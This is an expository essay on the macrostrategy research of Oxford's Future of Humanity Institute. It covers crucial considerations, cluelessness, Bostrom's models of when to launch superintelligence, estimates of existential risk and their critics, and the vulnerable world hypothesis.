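# The macrostrategy questions of the Future of Humanity Institute

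## The macrostrategy group and its search for crucial considerations

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to 2024. One of its four focus areas was macrostrategy, the study of how present-day actions may connect to long-term outcomes for humanity. The others were AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

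The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page gave the group one governing question: which crucial considerations shape what is at stake for the future of humanity? The group studied what future technologies could do (especially AI), population ethics, human enhancement, game theory, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations. It also worked on anthropics, which deals with evidence that only survivors can collect.

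Much of this work concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of it also leaned towards longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Other work was about what a spacefaring civilization could physically achieve, which Sandberg (2024) labels "grand futures" in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

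Four researchers did much of the central work. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher with a background in physics and computational neuroscience, founded and directed FHI. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, helped start the effective altruism movement and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a popular book on existential risk. Anders Sandberg, another Swede and one of Bostrom's first hires, led the research on grand futures. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his early case for nanotechnology, joined in 2011.

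Bostrom started the institute with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, enough to pay a few people for three years. The foundation Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the second grant went unspent. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff by Sandberg's count. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

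That account of the freeze is FHI's own, and Oxford has said very little in reply. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough sent the university detailed questions. It replied with a short statement that it regularly reviews its research structures and had decided to close this one. Bostrom told Ough that the official reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. The university had suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he wrote in 1996, and had then accepted his apology as sincere. By his account, it denied that the email played any part in the closure. Former insiders put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it repeatedly suffered badly for being uncooperative, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in his 2021 resignation letter, faulted Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

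### The 2014 lecture

Bostrom (2014) gave the phrase "crucial consideration" its fullest treatment in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in July 2014. He asked the audience to picture a hiker with a map and compass, fine-tuning the route and working out how much water to pour away. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the careful adjustment worthless because the needle could have been pointing anywhere.

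A crucial consideration for someone trying to do good is one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than only adjust it. Bostrom offered a more precise definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. He called a consideration crucial if it radically changes the expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Such a consideration can change whether a subgoal such as "speed up this technology" serves the utilitarian's ultimate standard, but it leaves the standard itself unchanged.

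Sometimes several such considerations appear in sequence, each reversing the conclusion of the last. Bostrom called the result a deliberation ladder. He first illustrated it with voting. One should vote because the better candidate should win, but not bother because one vote won't decide the election, but vote after all because the result affects millions of lives, and so on for another half a dozen turns. His serious example was whether to fund nanotechnology, meaning here manufacturing with atomic precision. Some of the steps in that example come from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

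1. Fund it. It promises better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it. Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly build it, and if responsible people hold back then irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't fund it. The responsible people are already ahead, so extra money only brings the danger closer and leaves less time to prepare.
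5. Fund it now, as heavily as possible. Almost nobody is preparing, and nobody will start in earnest until a huge project is under way. A project that begins early begins from a lower base and takes longer, which buys more years of serious preparation.
6. Oppose it. Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or ubiquitous surveillance might come first and remove much of the danger from nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would do nothing comparable about the danger from AI.
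7. Don't oppose it. A small group won't shift a national budget, and by trying it would make enemies among scientists. Better to befriend the nanotechnologists and press for safeguards.

Much of this depends on what Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless civilization collapses, people will eventually develop every possible technology of general use. If so, people can't choose whether to face nanotechnology, only when they face it and which technologies come before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% chance of ending civilization, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the other danger completely. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and 19% if nanotechnology does (10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%).

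Bostrom assumed the conjecture in the lecture without arguing for it. If it is false, and a treaty or lack of interest could keep a technology unbuilt for good, then the simple worry about weapons applies in full again, and the arguments about the race against irresponsible developers and about the right order both lose their force.

The advice to befriend the nanotechnologists also doesn't quite fit the series. It changes what a small group should do about nanotechnology, but not the judgment that slower nanotechnology would be better. Later in the same talk, Bostrom listed nanotechnology among the things he wanted less of. So the series changes direction partly because it mixes the question of whether more of something would be good with the question of whether anyone in the room can affect it.

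Bostrom gave four reasons why utilitarians in particular keep meeting these reversals. First, most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in the far future and in distant space, where nobody has any experience. People who want a healthy family and a decent career, by contrast, can draw on billions of earlier attempts, and evolution has probably fitted their wants to what they can get. Second, the utilitarian goal is hard to state if the universe may be infinite, since adding a finite amount of welfare to an infinite total doesn't change the total. Third, humanity may be near enough to a pivotal point in its history to see roughly what it involves, but not near enough to see what to do. Fourth, thinkers may have recently acquired new tools of inquiry and not yet found everything they can find with them.

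If new tools explain the reversals, they should eventually stop as researchers work through the tools' implications, but if the cause is lack of experience, they may continue indefinitely, because nobody gets feedback from a billion years ahead.

Since no one can climb to the top of the ladder, Bostrom proposed copying chess programs, which search some moves ahead, then stop and score the position by rough features such as material and king safety. For the score he used the reduction of existential risk (his "maxipok" rule). He then looked for signposts, which are features of the world that are easy to recognize and that one can more or less trust to be good or bad. "Maximize expected value" is no use as a signpost because it doesn't help evaluate any particular project. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to measure, but it is unclear whether more would be better.

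He presented his own list as tentative. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware, because faster machines would bring AI sooner and let people with less understanding build it. He wanted AI itself to arrive a little later, and the leading project to be many years ahead, so that it could slow down at the end without being overtaken. He also leaned towards slower progress in synthetic biology and, less confidently, towards slower work on emulating whole brains in software, a view some of his colleagues disputed. He favoured faster progress in biological cognitive enhancement, methods for controlling AI and international cooperation. He could not tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

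Long-run effects make even a trivial good deed hard to evaluate. Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who saves everyone a little time by setting up a mailing list. The main long-run effect might be slightly faster AI progress, in which case the secretary has probably made the world worse in expectation.

### Acting on an unfinished ladder

Someone who can put definite probabilities on things has a decent reason to act on her present verdict, even though the next step may reverse it. An argument she has not met yet could count for or against funding nanotechnology. If she had reason to expect it to count against, she should already have adjusted her estimate accordingly. So the average of her possible later estimates, taken over all the arguments she may still meet, equals her present one. She will often turn out to be wrong, but the present verdict is still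 her best bet.

The cluelessness objection challenges the assumption that she has such probabilities. Its best-known modern treatment is *Cluelessness* (2016), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do, and all its consequences, then follow from your good deed. These effects do not fade with time, and one can't count on them to cancel out, because in a random walk of *n* independent steps, the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of *n*. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

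She thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless, though. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to some distant disaster, there is an equally credible story in which walking past her does. If the two stories are assigned equal probability, they cancel exactly in the expected value, and only the foreseeable effects count. This argument needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability where the evidence favours neither side. The principle produces contradictions if applied without restriction, but Greaves considers it sound enough for such cases.

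Greaves is mainly concerned with what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect particular long-run effects, but those reasons point in different directions and are not mirror images of one another. The principle of indifference does not help in these cases. The nanotechnology ladder seems to be a clear example, because "an early project buys time to prepare" and "AI might come first" are separate claims about how the world works and do not cancel out by symmetry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make cluelessness a problem even for the decision to help the old lady.

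DiGiovanni (2025) takes this further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starting from the fact that people cannot even conceive of many of the futures that matter. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, and much of that list is missing. Intuition cannot fill the gap precisely, so the estimate is a range. If the estimated effect of choosing one plan over another runs from very bad to very good, and nothing favours any point within that range, there is no basis for preferring either plan. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, DiGiovanni accepts that impartial concern for all consequences justifies no preference between actions, but he denies that nothing matters, since people have other reasons for acting.

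A reply called *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness calls for modesty but argues that we can have an impartial reason to do something without first estimating its effect on the welfare of the whole universe.

Bostrom had told his audience in 2014 that he had no crisp answer, and offered some partial ones. They fare unevenly against the objection.

He advised against hasty action, especially if it was irrevocable, and in favour of more analysis. This advice works well where delay does little harm, but badly on the nanotechnology ladder, because several of its steps concern what happens while responsible people wait.

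He also advised people who meet a startling new argument to change their estimates by less than the argument seems to warrant, because people keep finding startling arguments. This discounting is a sensible way to restrain enthusiasm, but it works by moving an estimate back towards an earlier value, and DiGiovanni objects that there was never an estimate to adjust.

Another approach, the moral parliament, is meant for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory is given delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain, and the person does what they would have agreed on. This doesn't help predict the consequences of funding nanotechnology, but it gives the other delegates more say when the utilitarians cannot decide. Bostrom drew a similar conclusion for someone who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist. If new considerations keep reversing the altruistic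 side's conclusions, the person should give more weight to the egoistic side until the altruistic side settles. In practice, this is quite close to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

The last suggestion was to build civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, and to care more about whether it is inclined to use power well than about how much power it has. This is the most attractive of the replies, but Bostrom called it a reasonable guess and admitted that a further crucial consideration could overturn it too. The list is useful to readers who are willing to act on reasonable guesses. DiGiovanni argues that no such guess about the whole future is reasonable, and nothing in the lecture rebuts that argument.

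### The timing of superintelligence

Work on these questions has continued outside FHI. Bostrom founded the nonprofit Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its principal researcher. He still describes his aim as understanding humanity's "macrostrategic situation" and worries that missing one consideration could make well-meant efforts harmful. Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, studies related questions about the transition to advanced AI. According to Ough, Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Drexler continues to work on AI strategy.

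In 2014 Bostrom wanted AI to come a little later, and his recent work on the same question looks at first like a reversal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks what launch date would give them the most life.

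The first model is a single inequality. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, but has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97%. This limit is high mainly because the assumed life expectancy is so long. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

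A second model allows waiting. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m*₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a starting risk of 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the formula recommends launching at once, since waiting buys too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. At 10% a year it recommends a wait of about nine years, and at 90% a year less than two. Even in the nine-year case, launch comes with a risk of about 19% that everyone dies.

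Bostrom then adds that risk aversion lengthens the waits and a better quality of life after launch shortens them. His most important addition divides the timeline into the periods before and after a system capable enough to launch exists. He expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, when researchers can test the actual system. He summarizes his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability, then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

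Bostrom's 2026 position has more in common with his 2014 one than the slogan suggests. In 2014 he wanted the leading project to be far enough ahead to slow down at the end, and in 2026 the pause he likes best is one in which a frontrunner uses its lead to take extra precautions. The expected burst of safety work also resembles the step on the nanotechnology ladder where serious preparation begins only once the project is under way, and both support reaching that stage sooner. He has become much more specific about how pauses can go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous actors or into the military, hardware might accumulate and make the eventual jump more abrupt, or a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

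The largest difference is that the lecture judged everything by existential risk, and so by the whole future of humanity, while the paper leaves future people out. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, he already thought then that a person-affecting view favours faster AI, so the new result on its own is no evidence that he changed his mind. It does show that the choice of whom to count is itself a crucial consideration, because it can change whether faster AI seems good or bad without any new fact about AI.

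The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to cover the existential-risk perspective but, for length, left it to future work that "might never get done". He has so far neither reaffirmed nor withdrawn his 2014 preference for slower AI.

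## How likely existential catastrophe is and how much preventing it matters

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out the existential-risk perspective, which had been his main subject 23 years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts from the observation that stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support happy lives, so every year of delay in reaching the stars reduces the number of happy lives that will ever be lived.

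He made a rough estimate of the loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have at least outlined, the resources around one star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at a time across the supercluster. If each lives for a century, about 10²⁹ lives are lost for every second of delay. Readers who doubt that simulated people would count can use his more cautious figure of over ten trillion lives lost per second, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star.

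However, a delay removes only the start of a future that might last as long as the galaxies, while a catastrophe removes all of it. If a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point is worth ten million years of that value. Bostrom likewise says that a one-point cut in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. Since realistic delays last years or decades, he concludes that reducing existential risk, rather than haste, should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four", which he expresses as the Maxipok rule.

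The argument doesn't require strict utilitarianism. It works on most views that count extra good lives as a benefit and don't discount them heavily for being far away or numerous, but not on a person-affecting view. If no one alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each existing person, a harm comparable in scale to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, speed matters to them as well as safety, and Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. His 2026 comparison with risky surgery develops this idea.

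### What 200,000 years of survival can show

There is some evidence about the size of the risk from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humans have already survived, which covers even the natural hazards nobody has discovered. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards might miss some.

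Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, at a rate *m*. The chance of surviving *T* years is then exp(−*mT*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so:

- if *m* is 1 in 87,000, then *mT* is about 2.3 and the chance of lasting this long is about 10%;
- if *m* is 1 in 14,000, then *mT* is about 14.3 and the chance is less than one in a million.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat a rate above 1 in 14,000 as all but impossible, and one above 1 in 87,000 as unlikely. The 10% is the chance that we would have survived if the rate were 1 in 87,000. This differs from the chance that the rate is that high, which also depends on how plausible such a rate seemed beforehand.

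Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the 10% figure to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Other evidence fits these limits. The typical hominin species lasted 600,000 to a million years, and the five great mass extinctions came less than once every 100 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but humans survived the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

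An obvious worry about the method is that only survivors can use it. If humans could only have evolved after ten million years without a big asteroid strike, they would find no such strike in the ten million years before they evolved, however common big strikes really were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, argued that this kind of observation selection effect can make the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could find in their own past.

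Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this might distort their result. They assumed that a further step, such as language or science, had to happen before anybody could study the record, and that extinction might come first. If the step happens at random at a constant rate, the distortion is small however slow the step is. The stricter limit loosens by a factor of about 1.2 and the weaker one by less than 2. This is because, where extinction is frequent, the few who reach science before dying out must have got there quickly. If human species usually died out within 1,000 years, a typical scientist would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

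The method fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to arrive, because then every scientist would look back on about 200,000 years of human survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This suggests that the timing of such steps varies a lot, though the evidence is about art and tools rather than science.

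Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no bias to correct. Nobody can observe their own extinction, but people are more likely to exist where the risk is low, so our existence is evidence of low risk. This evidence makes up for the disasters we could not have seen. The argument depends on whether we may count our own existence as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not count it, which gives the more pessimistic answer, but even then their limit barely changes unless the schedule is nearly fixed.

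More seriously, the method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so our ancestors' survival is no evidence about nuclear weapons. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If we assume that just one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times the strictest limit on natural risk.

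### Ord's one in six

For human-made risks, Ord relied on judgment. The table sets his 2020 estimates from *The Precipice* beside the median answers from a 2008 conference at Oxford on global catastrophic risks, which Aird (2020) collected in a public database. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia, over the next 100 years, while the conference participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100.

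| Cause | Ord, 2020 | Conference median, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 | about 1 in 5 |
| Unaligned AI (superintelligent AI in 2008) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | no figure |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 (nanotechnology weapons only) |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
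| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | no figure |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | no figure |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | no figure |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | no figure |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | no figure |

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that these estimates were subjective and that readers need not share them after seeing the evidence in his book. He gave numbers because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten. The AI figure combines a 50% chance that people build something smarter than humanity this century with a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. He rates engineered pandemics as far more dangerous than natural ones because someone making a weapon might be trying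 to kill everybody, while a natural disease has no evolutionary advantage in doing so.

Ord's total already assumes that people will start to take the danger seriously. If they keep mostly ignoring it, his estimate is one in three. More than a quarter of the total comes from the two catch-all categories, "unforeseen" and "other".

Toby Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found that remarkably precise for such a subject, and the wide disagreement in the database of existential risk estimates supports his criticism. One critic, James Fodor, put the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 500,000. Another researcher put the risk from AI at 50%, while Fodor put it at 0.05%. Fodor warned readers not to take his own numbers very seriously. An average of the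 estimates wouldn't deserve much confidence either, because many of the people in the database knew each other and had seen each other's estimates.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024, Ord reviewed the four risks he considered most important but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path and scientists had become more confident that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause less than 5°C of warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big US–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.

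He called the picture mixed for pandemics and AI. Vaccine makers had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He worried about the AI race between the largest technology companies but welcomed governments' new interest in the technology. He was also somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents and might level off near human ability. Those reasons for reassurance are now much weaker, since developers run these models as agents for long stretches of work, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

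### Experts against superforecasters

The largest organized attempt to get better estimates of existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. They were rewarded for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

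The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The groups were proportionally closer on the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 20% and 9%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the groups' forecasts.

It is reasonable to start from a low probability of extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on extinction. The institute later checked the short-range questions from the same tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal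 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but predicting that AI will get good at mathematics is very different from predicting that it will kill everyone.

### If the danger never ends

It seems obvious that the higher the risk, the more it matters to reduce it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is wrong. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence is worth *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is

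*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r*

Here 1 − *r* is the chance of getting through this century, and *v*/*r* is what getting through it is worth. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of survival goes up by *fr*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

A higher *r* means there is more risk to remove, but the future saved is shorter in the same proportion, so *r* cancels out. Even removing all the risk this century gains only one century's worth of value.

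This conflicts with Bostrom's figure of ten million years. If the risk is 20% a century, getting through this century is worth five centuries, including this one, which is far less than a billion years. Bostrom's figure was for a reduction of one percentage point in the chance that humanity never settles the stars. Reducing this century's risk by one point achieves that only if later centuries are nearly safe. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists confusing cumulative risk with the risk in a single period as one of the mistakes that inflate such calculations.

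In a more generous version of the model, the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, as it might if humanity spread and prospered. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2%. So people who believe the risk is high and permanent have the weakest grounds for calling its reduction astronomically important.

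They can still call reducing existential risk important. Cutting this century's risk by 1% of its current level would be worth a year of everyone's existence, which is a large benefit by the standards of most charities.

The usual reply is that the danger will not last. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and Ord calls it the "precipice". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries.

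As an invented example, suppose that every century has equal value and that the risk is 20% per century for three centuries, including this one, then one in a million per century for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 12,800 centuries. If the later risk is 1% per century instead, the same cut is worth only about 1.3 centuries. For the cut to have the larger value, the risk has to fall soon to almost zero and stay there for millions of years, so even a large fall may not be enough.

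Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such a dangerous period could last only a few centuries, because humanity will either bring the risk down or fail to survive. That is true, but it doesn't make it likely that humanity will bring the risk down. Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported.

Thorstad's critics answer that bringing the risk close to zero doesn't need to be likely. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, his conclusion requires believing there is essentially no chance of it. Someone who gives the optimistic version more than a 1% chance still gets an expected gain of at least 128 centuries. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will or won't last a billion years.

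This is a good answer to anyone who takes the constant-risk model as a prediction. But it makes Bostrom's argument depend on the chance that near-perfect safety lasts for millions of years, and neither the fossil record nor the forecasting tournament offers any evidence about that. How much the argument should persuade you then depends on how willing you are to let a small and very uncertain probability decide the question.

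### Surviving is not enough

Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the long term have also objected to maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the claim that such people should work only on existential risk. They accept that the claim would be right if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because the only way to help would then be to make the good futures more likely.

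Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects that division of futures. Its summary argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. People alive now could affect what gets locked in, when it happens and whether it happens at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% risk of losing everything and that the average surviving future is 20% as good as the best one. Halving the risk adds 1% of the best possible value. Raising the average from 20% to 25% adds 4.5%, but a strict follower of Maxipok would ignore that opportunity.

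Defenders of Maxipok can reply that existential catastrophe has always included more than extinction. If bad values take hold permanently and leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, that is a drastic loss of humanity's potential, and preventing it is already part of Maxipok. On this view, most of the lock-in that MacAskill and Assadi worry about is existential risk. Bostrom also offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can have some exceptions.

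The reply is fair, but it makes the rule much less definite. Preventing extinction is a fairly clear task, while preventing any drastic shortfall from the best possible future requires deciding what that future would be and how large a shortfall is drastic. The wider definition also leaves some cases unclear. If two civilizations divided the universe equally and only one did anything good with its half, half the possible value would be lost forever. It is unclear whether that counts as a catastrophe, but raising the share put to good use from half to three-quarters would obviously be worth a great deal.

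## Whether some technology would devastate civilization by default

Ord gave a 1 in 30 chance to human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom tried to work out what such a danger would be like and what it would take to survive one.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, so they can't put a ball back. Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

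Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more.

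The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that over 99% of the population strongly oppose.
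- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

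He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's type 1, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause devastation by itself. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation. The remedy has to reach every individual, because punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die.

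In "safe first strike" (type 2a), only a few powerful states can cause the devastation, but they have strong reasons to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect enough of their weapons to survive a surprise attack to hit back, partly because submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have fared far better, and fear alone could have started a war. States need some way to bind one another to prevent this, and surveillance of ordinary citizens would not help.

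In "worse global warming" (type 2b), a great many people each do a little damage for an everyday reason such as saving money. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Because dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments could penalize polluters afterwards and wouldn't need to catch every one in the act. But nearly all the large countries would have to take part.

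In "surprising strangelets" (type 0), a physics experiment that everyone thought safe accidentally starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Analysts consider the chance negligible, but experts sometimes get such calculations wrong. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield six megatons, and it yielded fifteen. The obvious remedy is more checking before anyone goes ahead. Policing and treaties would not be enough, because Bostrom defines this type so that even a well-coordinated world would have chosen to proceed.

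Bostrom considers four general ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building very effective preventive policing, and building effective global governance.

### Restricting technology

Stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually develop every useful technology, because a defence is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon. Even a month's delay matters if every month without a defence carries a significant risk. For example, he would speed up work on disease monitoring and air filtration but hesitate to speed up the development of machines that make DNA.

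Avoiding a black ball, a technology that would devastate civilization by default, requires people to guess which technologies are dangerous before developing them, and some of those people must also want to act on the guess. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom relies largely on altruists to act, while markets undersupply safety because everyone shares the benefit. Nielsen suggests changing the incentives, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harm their products do. Such a tax suits recurring harms like misinformation. A black ball might do its damage only once, so a government would have to base the tax on a forecast of the harm, which is difficult to make.

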